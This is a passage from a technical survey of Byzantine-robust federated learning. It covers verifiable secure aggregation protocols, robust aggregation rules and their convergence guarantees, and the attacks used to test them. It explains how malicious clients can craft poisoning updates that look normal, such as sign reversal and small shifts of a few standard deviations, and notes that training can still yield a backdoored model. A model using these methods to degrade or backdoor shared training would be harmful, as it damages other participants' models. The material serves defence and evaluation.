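In EIFFeL, clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update and a proof that the update is valid into pieces, and sends a piece to every other client. Each recipient checks its piece and reports to the server, which uses error correction to cope with false reports. The server then adds up only the updates that passed. The operator can choose any check that can be written as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, including a norm bound.

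EIFFeL tolerates malicious clients if they make up less than about a third of all clients, or at most 32 out of 100. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used it to train a digit classifier with 100 clients, 10 of them sending poisoned updates. The classifier was as accurate as one trained without poisoning, and each round took 2.4 seconds. The main drawback is the amount of communication, because every client sends pieces of its whole update to every other client. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) give a figure of 94 megabytes per client for 100 clients and an update of 10,000 entries, compared with the 31 kilobytes the same update would take without protection.

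ACORN keeps the masks and adds much shorter proofs. Each client proves that its update is within the limits and that it masked the update correctly with a key it has committed to. The clients also prove jointly that their keys add up to the total the server uses to remove the masks. ACORN's two versions differ in what happens when someone cheats.

ACORN-detect aborts, so it still allows denial of service. The proportional increase in a client's computing time depends on how long the training itself takes. For a small image model with 62,000 parameters, computing time rose from 0.86 to 18.8 seconds per round. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, it rose from 285 to 520 seconds. The data sent increased by at most 5% in these tests.

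ACORN-robust identifies the cheating clients and removes them. Clients that share a mask must both commit to it, so a mismatch shows that one of them is lying. This check fails if both are malicious, so the protocol makes clients commit before they learn whom they will share masks with. The protocol guarantees an honest server a valid sum as long as the numbers of cheating and missing clients stay below chosen limits. Bell and colleagues did not benchmark this version, but they calculated that with 1,000 clients and about 262,000 entries, each client would send 1.35 megabytes if the protocol must tolerate 5% malicious clients and 5% dropouts, and 14 megabytes if it must tolerate 33% of each.

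The drawback of ACORN-robust is that it needs many exchanges between clients and server. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) estimate in *Armadillo* that it takes 9 to 13 exchanges to produce one sum from 1,000 clients. Some clients miss the deadline at each exchange, and the losses add up. If a protocol can tolerate 10% dropouts in total, only about 1% of clients can drop out at each of nine exchanges, so the server has to wait longer every time.

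Armadillo needs three exchanges. Each client encrypts its update with its own key, using a form of encryption in which the sum of the keys decrypts the sum of the updates. Each client then splits its key among a randomly chosen committee of clients. The committee members add up the pieces they hold and send only the totals to the server, which uses them to recover the sum of the keys.

A malicious client might send good pieces to some committee members and bad pieces to others. A member that receives a bad piece can send the server a complaint with proof. The server checks the proof, rejects false complaints, and removes the client if the complaint is valid. If corrupt committee members send wrong totals, the server can use error correction to recover the right sum. With a committee of 512 and the paper's settings, this works if twice the number of corrupt members plus the number of missing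 members is at most 180. For example, the server could tolerate 60 corrupt and 60 missing members.

Ma and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients, with 1%, 5% or 10% of them malicious. Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds to produce a sum, most of it spent waiting for replies. ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds, not counting the server's computation. But Armadillo's tests stopped at about 16,000 parameters, fewer than in the smallest model used to test ACORN. With that many parameters, each client sends 660 kilobytes, roughly ten times as much as the parameters would take up as 32-bit numbers.

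| Protocol | If a client cheats | Malicious clients | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, extended | Server aborts | One can block a round | Lost rounds |
| ACORN-detect | Server aborts | One can block a round | Lost rounds, time to make proofs |
| EIFFeL | Server removes the bad update | Fewer than about a third | Data sent between clients |
| ACORN-robust | Server removes the client | Up to a chosen limit | 9 to 13 exchanges per sum |
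| Armadillo | Server removes the client | Simulated with up to 10% | Time to make proofs, small models only |

The proofs also create a new way to overload the server. Armadillo's server saves time by checking many proofs together. If the combined check fails, the server checks them one by one, so an attacker can slow it down by sending a single invalid proof. However, the individual checks show which client sent the invalid proof, and the operator can then ban that client.

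The privacy guarantees of Armadillo and ACORN-robust also assume that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn more than it should. Operators who need protection from a server that breaks the protocol can't rely on either.

### A valid update can still be harmful

Reversing every sign in an honest update doesn't change its norm. The reversed update therefore passes any norm bound that the original passes, and the client can truthfully prove that it does, but it pushes the model in the wrong direction. In the earlier ten-client example, the two attackers still halved training speed while staying within the limit.

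Input validation limits how much each client can change the sum, but it doesn't show that an update came from honest training. Bell and colleagues recommend norm bounds as a defence but note that some attacks on rare inputs still work. In the Flamingo paper, Ma and colleagues describe strong guarantees against malicious inputs as an open problem.

Aggregation rules such as the median depend on comparing individual updates. Ordinary secure aggregation gives the server only their sum, so to apply such a rule the operator has to give up some privacy or use a protocol that needs more computation or communication.

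## Choosing an aggregation rule that guarantees convergence

A server that can see individual updates can replace the average with a rule that a few extreme values can't control. Several such rules come with a *convergence guarantee*, a theorem about where training ends up when at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine. (From here on, $f$ is a number of clients, not a loss.)

The operator has to choose $f$ in advance. When the server samples clients, $f$ has to cover the Byzantine clients active in a given round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that these clients can make up a larger share of a round than Byzantine clients do of the whole population.

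### The goal

Robust training tries to reduce the *honest loss*, the average loss over the honest clients' data:

$$F_H(w) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{k\in H} F_k(w)$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest clients, and $F_k(w)$ is client $k$'s average loss, as before. Every honest client counts equally, whereas federated averaging gives more weight to clients with more examples. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a training method $(f,\varepsilon)$-resilient if it outputs parameters $\hat w$ with

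$$\|\nabla F_H(\hat w)\|^2 \le \varepsilon$$

whatever the $f$ Byzantine clients send. A small gradient means that no small change to the parameters would reduce the honest loss by much. It doesn't mean that the loss is as low as it could be. Finding the lowest loss of a neural network is computationally intractable in general, so theorems about ordinary training settle for a small gradient too.

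No method can reach this goal if at least half the clients are Byzantine. Attackers who match the honest clients in number can behave exactly like honest clients with different data, so the server cannot tell which half to follow.

### How the rules work

The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two. In the earlier ten-client example, two attackers sent −100 and the honest updates had a mean of 1.0. The sorted values are

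−100, −100, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3

and the median is 0.925.

The *trimmed mean* removes the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With two values cut from each end, the example gives 5.5/6, or about 0.917. A malicious value can survive the trimming only if it lies within the range of the honest values. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) explains that a malicious value larger than every honest one is among the $f$ largest, so the server removes it. The same holds at the lower end.

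The *geometric median* treats each update $x_i$ as a point in space and looks for the point $y$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_y \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y - x_i\|$$

The geometric median minimizes the sum of its distances to the updates. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the plain average. Because the distances aren't squared, an update's influence doesn't grow with its distance from the result, so attackers gain little by sending enormous values. The geometric median has no closed formula, so servers approximate it iteratively. With only one parameter it is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 0.925.

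*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, selects one client's update and discards the others. In the version that recent proofs use, the server scores each update by its average squared distance to the $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and selects the update with the lowest score. The original version counts one neighbour fewer, and *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) gives its usual condition as $n \ge 2f+3$.

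*MultiKrum* computes the same scores as Krum and averages the $m$ lowest-scoring updates. Setting $m=1$ gives Krum, and $m=n$ gives the plain average. In the example, the updates 0.95 and 1.05 tie for the lowest score, so Krum returns one of them. MultiKrum with $m=8$ averages the eight honest updates and gets exactly 1.0.

MultiKrum gets that perfect result only because −100 is so far from the honest values. If the attackers send 0.6 instead, MultiKrum discards one of their values along with the honest 1.3 and returns 0.91. The median and the trimmed mean don't change, because 0.6 is still below every honest value and both rules depend on the order of the extreme values, not their size.

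*Centred clipping* is closer to norm bounding. The server starts from a guess at the average, caps the length of each update's difference from that guess at a fixed value, and averages the results. *Bulyan* applies Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates and then takes their trimmed mean. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), this combination has some of the robustness of both rules, but also their limitations.

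The rules also differ in how much computation they need. The computation for a coordinate-wise median grows linearly with the number of clients. Krum and MultiKrum compare every pair of client updates, so with 1,000 clients the server computes about 500,000 distances, each over all the model's parameters.

### Measuring a rule's worst case

An example with one parameter can't show how badly a rule might do, so the theory uses a worst-case measure. Allouah and colleagues call an aggregation rule $R$ *$(f,\kappa)$-robust* if

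$$\|R(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

for all possible updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients, where $\bar x_S$ is the average update in $S$. The left side is the rule's squared error if the clients in $S$ are the honest ones. The right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of their updates. The condition has to hold for every $S$ because the server doesn't know who is honest.

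In the ten-client example, the variance among the honest clients is 0.0356. The median differs from the honest mean by 0.075, a squared error of 0.0056, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.16. The plain average differs from the honest mean by 20.2, and the ratio is about 11,500. The attackers could make that ratio arbitrarily large by sending larger numbers, so no finite $\kappa$ bounds it for the plain average.

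A rule that satisfies the condition with $\kappa = 8$ also satisfies it with $\kappa = 100$, so a published $\kappa$ may be much larger than necessary. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the *robustness coefficient* $\kappa^*$ as the smallest $\kappa$ for which a rule satisfies the condition. It equals the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance over all inputs and all choices of the honest clients.

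Coefficients from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can define them differently. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) uses distances that aren't squared. With that definition, the bound for the coordinate-wise median grows with the square root of the number of parameters, a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters, while the bound for the geometric median doesn't grow. With squared distances, neither bound depends on the size of the model.

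### From the coefficient to the error floor

The theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* covers a simple form of training. In each round every honest client computes the gradient of its loss on all its data. The server combines the gradients with a rule $R$ and takes a step of size $1/L$ in the opposite direction, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradients can change as the parameters move. The theorem also assumes a limit $G^2$ on heterogeneity:

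$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{k\in H}\|\nabla F_k(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 \quad\text{for every } w$$

If the rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust, then after $T$ rounds

$$\|\nabla F_H(\hat w)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,\big(F_H(w_0)-F^*\big)}{T}$$

where $w_0$ is the starting point and $F^*$ is the lowest possible honest loss. The last term shrinks as training continues: with ten times as many rounds it is a tenth as large. The term $4\kappa G^2$ never shrinks. It is the *error floor*, and it comes from Byzantine clients and heterogeneity together. If the honest clients all have the same gradients, $G$ is zero and the floor disappears.

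The reason for the floor is visible in a single step. By the definition of robustness, the server's combined gradient differs from the true honest gradient by an error whose squared length is at most $\kappa G^2$. A short calculation then shows that the step lowers the honest loss by at least

$$\frac{1}{2L}\Big(\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2 - \kappa G^2\Big).$$

Every round makes progress, whatever the attackers do, as long as the squared length of the honest gradient is above $\kappa G^2$. Once it drops to that level, the attackers may be able to cancel the progress completely. The server can't observe the honest gradient, so it keeps the model from the round with the shortest combined gradient.

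Clients normally compute gradients on small random batches, which adds noise that can hide an attack. Allouah and colleagues prove a similar result for this case if each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum. Momentum also helps against attackers who repeat a small push every round. This result is weaker than the earlier one because it holds only on average over the random batches, the noise shrinks with the square root of $T$, and the constant in front of $\kappa G^2$ is 36 instead of 4. Neither result covers federated averaging as used on phones, where each client takes many training steps before it reports.

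### Comparing the rules

The table is for a federation of 20 clients, at most four of them Byzantine. Its bounds for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles and colleagues, and those for the other rules come from *Fixing by Mixing*. The last column gives the error floor that the theorem guarantees, calculated from the upper bound on the coefficient.

| Rule | $\kappa^*$ is at least | $\kappa^*$ is at most | Guaranteed floor |
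|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any rule | 0.33 | | |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.7 | $10.7\,G^2$ |
| MultiKrum, $m=16$ | 1.33 | 4.4 | $17.7\,G^2$ |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.29 | 7.1 | $28.4\,G^2$ |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.8 | $31.1\,G^2$ |

No aggregation rule can guarantee a squared error below $f/(n-2f)$ times the variance of the honest clients' values, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of attackers. With 20 clients and four attackers, this factor is 4/12, or one third. Suppose 16 clients send 0 and four send 1. If the four who sent 1 are the attackers, the honest clients all agree and the rule has to return 0. But those four may be honest clients with unusual data, while the attackers are among the 16 who sent 0. The honest mean is then 4/16 = 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. The server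 receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so no rule can avoid this error.

Krum's lower bound, $(n-2)/(n-2f+2)$ when $n$ is even, comes from a case where clients split almost evenly between two values. For example, among 20 clients, nine honest clients send 1, seven honest clients send 0, and four attackers send 0. Krum returns 0 because eleven of the 20 values are 0, although the honest mean is 0.56. Both medians also return 0, so the same lower bound holds for them. The trimmed mean returns 0.42.

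MultiKrum has a different weakness. Suppose twelve honest clients send 0, four honest clients send −1, and the attackers send 0.99. The attackers are slightly closer to the majority than the honest minority is, so MultiKrum discards the minority and keeps the attackers. It returns about 0.25, but the honest mean is −0.25. As the attackers' value approaches 1, the ratio approaches $4f/(n-2f)$, which is 1.33 here.

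The upper bound for Krum is $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$, slightly below the 8.0 that Allouah and colleagues had proved. The one for MultiKrum with $m=n-f$ is

$$\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2.$$

With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, all the ranges overlap, so these bounds don't prove that any rule has a better worst case than another. Krum's true coefficient could be 1.3 and MultiKrum's 4.4, or the other way round. An operator who wants the strongest proven guarantee should choose the trimmed mean, but its guarantee may be stronger only because its proof is tighter. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians as an open problem.

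The rules are easier to rank when there are fewer attackers. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean's coefficient is at most 0.84, while Krum's and the medians' are at least 1.2, so the trimmed mean is provably better in the worst case. MultiKrum's coefficient is between 0.5 and 2.6, so its rank is still unsettled. With one Byzantine client in 1,000, the trimmed mean's coefficient is at most 0.006, but Krum's and the medians' are still about 1, because a single attacker can change the result when honest clients are closely split, however many clients there are.

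Many practitioners prefer MultiKrum to Krum, and MultiKrum's upper bound gives some support for that choice. When attackers are rare, the bound starts to fall once $m$ exceeds about 17% of the clients and is lowest at $m=n-f$, so there is little reason to choose a smaller $m$.

### Limits that no rule can remove

A better rule can lower $\kappa$ but can't remove the floor. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that for every training method there are honest clients and attackers that leave the squared honest gradient at least on the order of

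$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2.$$

More rounds or more computation don't help, because the server can't distinguish an attacker from an honest client with rare data. Allouah and colleagues' theorem matches this limit, up to a constant, for any rule whose $\kappa$ shrinks in proportion to $f/n$. The trimmed mean meets this condition as long as the Byzantine share stays clearly below half, but Krum and the medians don't.

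Both results assume that a single number $G^2$ bounds the disagreement among honest clients at all parameter values. This assumption fails even for very simple models. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two clients that each fit the prediction $w\cdot a$ to one data point. One client has input $a=1$ and target 0, so its gradient is $w$. The other has input 0 and target 1, so its prediction and gradient are always 0. The variance of the two gradients is $w^2/4$, which grows without limit as $w$ does.

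They therefore allow the disagreement to grow with the honest gradient:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{k\in H}\|\nabla F_k(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2$$

In the two-client example the honest gradient is $w/2$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

This more realistic assumption lowers the *breakdown point*, the share of Byzantine clients at which no guarantee is possible. It is not 1/2 but

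$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

| $B$ | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine clients out of 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3 |

The proof uses three groups of clients. One group of $f$ clients pulls the model strongly towards a point $z$, another group of $f$ pulls it just as strongly towards 0, and the remaining $n-2f$ pull it very weakly towards 0. Either of the strong groups could be the attackers. The weak group is the largest, but its gradients are so small that it hardly affects where the honest loss is lowest. If $f/n$ reaches the breakdown point, $z$ can be arbitrarily far from 0 without violating the condition on $G$ and $B$, and the server will be badly wrong in one of the two cases.

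The error rises steeply before the breakdown point. For losses with a single well-defined minimum, the gap between the model's honest loss and the lowest possible one is at least proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, the fraction is 0.33 for $B=0$ and 0.5 for $B=1$. At $B^2=2$ it is 1, and at $B^2=3$ its denominator is zero. An operator who knows only that a rule "tolerates up to half" could therefore be past the limit with a fifth of the clients malicious. $B$ is also hard to measure, because it is defined over only the honest clients and the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

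If $G=0$, the honest clients' gradients all vanish at the same point and the floor disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this is typical of networks with enough parameters to fit every client's data. As training approaches that point, the honest updates become more alike and malicious ones stand out more. They prove that training converges fully when $G=0$, provided $B^2$ is small enough for the given share of attackers. But honest clients' data sometimes conflict. If two people finish the same sentence with different words, a keyboard model that sees only the sentence can't fit both perfectly, so $G$ stays above zero.

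### How long training takes

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, divide the final error into a Byzantine part that never goes away and an optimisation part $\epsilon$ that training can make as small as it likes. They proved lower limits on both. For neural networks and other losses with many valleys, the number of noisy gradients needed to reach a given $\epsilon$ is at least on the order of

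$$\frac{L\Delta\sigma^2}{\epsilon^4}\left(\rho\delta+\frac{1}{(1-\delta)n}\right)+\frac{L\Delta}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the initial excess loss, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each gradient, and $\delta$ is the assumed share of Byzantine clients. The product $\rho\delta$ has roughly the same role as $\kappa$.

Without attackers, adding clients reduces the effect of noise because their errors average out, as the term with $n$ in the denominator shows. The term $\rho\delta$ doesn't shrink if the proportions of honest and Byzantine clients stay the same, so beyond some point a larger federation no longer trains faster. With 16 honest clients, four Byzantine ones and the best possible $\kappa$ of 0.33, the bracket is 0.33 + 0.06, about six times what it would be without the Byzantine term. The formula leaves out constants, so this is only a rough guide to scale.

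Shi and colleagues also designed methods that reach both limits, up to logarithmic factors. They combined robust rules with two standard ways to speed up training, acceleration (which uses the direction of earlier steps) and variance reduction (which cancels some of the noise). The theory of how fast robust training can converge is therefore nearly complete for this model of heterogeneity, in which $B=0$.

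Most of this theory concerns plain gradient steps, but developers of large models increasingly use other optimisers. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) extends the convergence guarantee to Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the momentum for each parameter matrix so that the step is equally large in all the matrix's main directions. In the robust version, each client sends its momentum, and the server combines the messages with a robust rule before applying the Muon step.

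The floor remains. Heterogeneity alone contributes

$$\frac{4c\delta\,\zeta}{1-4c\delta B}$$

to the bound on the gradient's length, where $\zeta$ and $B$ are counterparts of $G$ and $B$ for a different measure of length, and $c\delta$ describes the quality of the rule. The theorem applies only if $4c\delta B<1$. In the worst case $c\delta$ is at least 1/2, so $B$ has to be below 1/2 and the floor is at least $2\zeta$.

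In the experiments, 25 clients trained a ten-class image classifier, and a geometric median combined their updates. With five Byzantine clients and an attack that adapted to the defence, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy and the next best optimiser 41.3%. With eight Byzantine clients and a different attack, Muon reached 69.1% when the clients' data differed most, and 86.9% and 90.1% in two settings where the data differed less. The lower accuracy on more varied data is consistent with a floor that rises with heterogeneity, although the experiment didn't measure the theorem's constants.

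### Making honest updates more alike

Robust rules can do harm even when nobody attacks. Suppose about half the clients send 1 and the rest send −1. The mean is close to 0, but Krum and the medians return a value at or near 1 or −1. *SpectralKrum* describes a related problem, in which honest updates form several clusters and the geometric median can be a compromise that suits no client.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the data differed between clients. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping lost no accuracy, but the operator has to choose its length limit, and its proof covers at most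 10% Byzantine clients.

Their remedy is *bucketing*. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. In this test, buckets of two raised accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% with the coordinate-wise median and from 82.6% to 97.3% with the geometric median.

Averaging within buckets of $s$ inputs divides the variance of the honest inputs by $s$. But one attacker can corrupt its bucket's average, so the share of bad inputs can grow by a factor of $s$. With 20 clients and four attackers, buckets of two give ten averages, of which up to four are bad. Buckets of three give seven averages, and if the four attackers land in different buckets, a majority of the averages are bad. The guarantee for bucketing therefore holds on average over the shuffles, and an unlucky shuffle can do worse.

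Bucketing also helped when five of 25 clients were malicious and all copied the same honest client, which gave that client's data too much weight. It raised accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2% with the geometric median and from 37.3% to 53.2% with Krum. Plain averaging did better than either against this attack, at 92.7%.

*Nearest-neighbour mixing*, the method that gives *Fixing by Mixing* its name, involves no chance. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, counting itself, and then applies a robust rule. If the rule alone has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

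$$\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

Mixing improves the bound when attackers are rare. With 100 clients, five of them Byzantine, the upper bound for Krum drops from 6.2 to 3.0. For the federation of 20 with four Byzantine clients, the formula gives $2(\kappa+1)$, which is worse than $\kappa$, so the proof does not justify adding mixing there.

Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and very different data on each client. They ran five attacks against each defence. The table shows each defence's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0%.

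| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing improved every rule's worst result, even though its bound predicts no gain in this setting. The trimmed mean has the best proven coefficient but did far worse without mixing than the geometric median. The coefficient is therefore a poor guide to how rules compare against particular attacks, and an operator with this few clients should rely on tests as well as proofs. Mixing can also reduce accuracy. Under one attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone but 81.3% with mixing. The figures are optimistic for every method because they are the best accuracy reached at any point in training.

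For a small federation with varied data, the trimmed mean with mixing is a reasonable first choice. Its worst result in these tests was better than that of any other rule, and it doesn't depend on a favorable random shuffle. The server needs enough computing power to compare every pair of updates, as it does for Krum.

### Outcomes the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem bounds the gradient of the training loss, but users care about accuracy on new data, and the theory has no formula for converting $4\kappa G^2$ into that accuracy. The gradient can be small on a plateau where the loss is still high. Even without attackers, a model can fit the training data well and do badly on new data.

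The honest gradient can also be small when the model is useless to a minority of clients. Suppose 95 of 100 honest clients have a gradient of zero, because the model already fits their data, and the other five have identical gradients of length 1. The average gradient has length 0.05, and its square is 0.0025. The honest variance is 0.0475, so even with the small coefficient of 0.33 the theorem allows a squared gradient of 0.063. Training could therefore meet the guarantee and stop before the model fits the other five clients' data. In the Muon experiments, Malinovsky and colleagues found that average accuracy under the adaptive attack was 74.0%, but accuracy on the worst class was only 25.1%, compared with 72.4% without an attack.

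The theorem also gives no guarantee about the model's output for any particular input. The honest loss is an average over the examples that honest clients hold. If no honest client has a photo with a small letter F in the corner, such photos contribute nothing to the loss, and its gradient can be exactly zero whatever the model outputs for them. Training can therefore converge as the theorem guarantees and still produce a model with a backdoor.

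## Testing the guarantee with attacks that resemble normal updates

A convergence guarantee limits how far the server's combined update can be from the honest average. The most effective availability attacks exploit the deviation that this limit still allows. Almost any robust rule will pass a test that uses only random noise or enormous updates, so such a test doesn't show how much deviation the rule allows.

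### What each attack tests

In this table, $\bar g$ is the average honest gradient and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the honest values for parameter $j$.

| Attack | What malicious clients send | Weakness it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | A gradient large enough to turn the average around | No limit on one client's influence |
| Orthogonal gradient | A gradient that puts the average at right angles to $\bar g$ | Monitoring that checks only whether the model is changing |
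| A little is enough | $\bar g_j - z\sigma_j$ for every parameter $j$ | Filters that accept anything within the honest spread |
| Inner-product manipulation | A negative multiple of $\bar g$ | Guarantees that limit distance but not direction |
| Fitted attack | The most harmful update that a known rule will accept | Reliance on keeping the rule secret |

Bouaziz and colleagues ran the first three attacks against MultiKrum, set to tolerate 10% malicious gradients. The model sorted small photographs into ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The attackers couldn't see the honest gradients, so they estimated them from similar data of their own. The table shows the best accuracy the model reached.

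| Malicious share | Reversal | Orthogonal | A little is enough |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 41.7% |
| 5% | 63.2% | 65.3% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 65.9% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

With plain averaging, all three attacks reduced accuracy to about 10%, even at a malicious share of 1%. MultiKrum does clearly better, but an evaluator who tested it only against reversal and orthogonal gradients at 5% would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

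### How an ordinary-looking update can reverse a step

Late in training, honest updates are small on average but still differ from one another. To see what this does to the ten-client example, subtract 0.95 from every honest value. The eight honest clients now send

−0.25, −0.15, −0.05, 0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35,

and their mean is 0.05. Both attackers send −0.25, the same value as one of the honest clients.

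| | Early, attackers send −100 | Late, attackers send −0.25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest mean | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.925 | −0.025 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.917 | −0.033 |
| Krum | 0.95 or 1.05 | −0.05 |
| MultiKrum, $m=8$ | 1.0 | −0.088 |
| Plain average | −19.2 | −0.01 |

Every rule now moves the parameter the wrong way, although no update looks unusual. MultiKrum does worst because it discards the honest updates of 0.25 and 0.35 and keeps both attackers' updates.

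The median's error is 0.075 in both columns. It depends only on how many values lie below the middle, so −0.25 causes the same error as −100. This error hardly matters early in training, when the honest mean is 1.0, but late in training it is larger than the honest mean. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because the squared honest mean (0.0025) has already fallen below the squared error (0.0056).

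Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, based inner-product manipulation on this difference between distance and direction. A small step along the server's combined gradient $u$ reduces the honest loss only if the inner product $u\cdot\bar g$ is positive. That is certain as long as

$$\|u-\bar g\| < \|\bar g\|.$$

When the honest gradient is shorter than the error the rule permits, attackers may be able to make the product negative by sending the honest gradient with its sign reversed, scaled to a plausible length. In the example, −0.25 is −5 times the honest mean. Xie and colleagues broke both Krum and the coordinate-wise median this way.

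### Small shifts in every parameter

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can keep their updates within the normal variation among honest updates without seeing anyone else's data. If clients' data are similar, the malicious clients can estimate each parameter's mean and standard deviation from updates they compute honestly on their own data. They then all send the estimated mean shifted by $z$ standard deviations.

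To control a median, the attackers need a majority of clients to submit values at least as extreme as theirs, and honest clients can count towards that majority. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, they need two honest clients with values further out than their own. The paper's formula gives $z=1.75$ for this case. Looking for those two among only the 26 honest clients, rather than all 50, gives a safer 1.4.

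The formula isn't a good guide to the strongest attack. For 12 attackers among 51 clients, it gives a $z$ of only about 0.6, but the attacks in the main experiments used values of 1 and 1.5 and did severe damage. Bouaziz and colleagues search for the $z$ that moves the server's result furthest, and an evaluator should do the same.

Krum is especially vulnerable, for a geometric reason. Suppose honest updates differ from their mean by independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. The average squared distance between two honest updates is then $2d\sigma^2$. The average squared distance from an honest update to one that sits $z\sigma$ from the mean in every parameter is

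$$(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2.$$

For $z$ below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. The attackers also send identical updates, so the distance between them is zero. With 12 attackers among 51 clients and $z=1$, the squared distances to the 39 nearest updates add up to $54d\sigma^2$ for an attacker and $76d\sigma^2$ for an honest client, so Krum picks an attacker.

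Baruch and colleagues had 20% of clients shift their updates by one standard deviation while training a photo classifier that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Relative to that baseline, accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with the trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. Accuracy with Krum fell by a third even when only 5% of clients were malicious.

Plain averaging did best because the honest clients' updates dilute the attack to a fifth of a standard deviation. It is still not a sensible defence, because an attacker who suspects that the server uses it can have one client send an enormous update while the others continue the subtle attack.

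### Why small biases add up, and how memory helps

Random errors partly cancel over time, but errors that always point the same way add up. If noise moves a parameter by about 0.05 in a random direction each round, the parameter ends up about 0.5 from where it started after 100 rounds. A constant bias of 0.05 per round moves it by 5.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this defeats every method that ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds. Even if all the honest clients draw their data from the same source, the expected excess loss can stay at least on the order of

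$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of Byzantine clients, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in an honest gradient, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The result covers Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean.

Tracking clients across rounds can help a server distinguish attackers from honest clients. Suppose that in every round, five of 100 clients send 1 and the rest send 0. If all the clients are honest and a different random five send 1 each time, the true mean is 0.05. If the same five send 1 every time and they are attackers, the true mean is 0. A server that looks at one round at a time receives the same 100 numbers in both cases, but one that keeps track of clients can tell the cases apart after a few rounds.

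The remedy is *worker momentum*. Client $i$ sends a running average of its gradients,

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1},$$

in place of the latest gradient $g_{i,t}$. With $\beta=0.9$, this averages roughly the last ten gradients.

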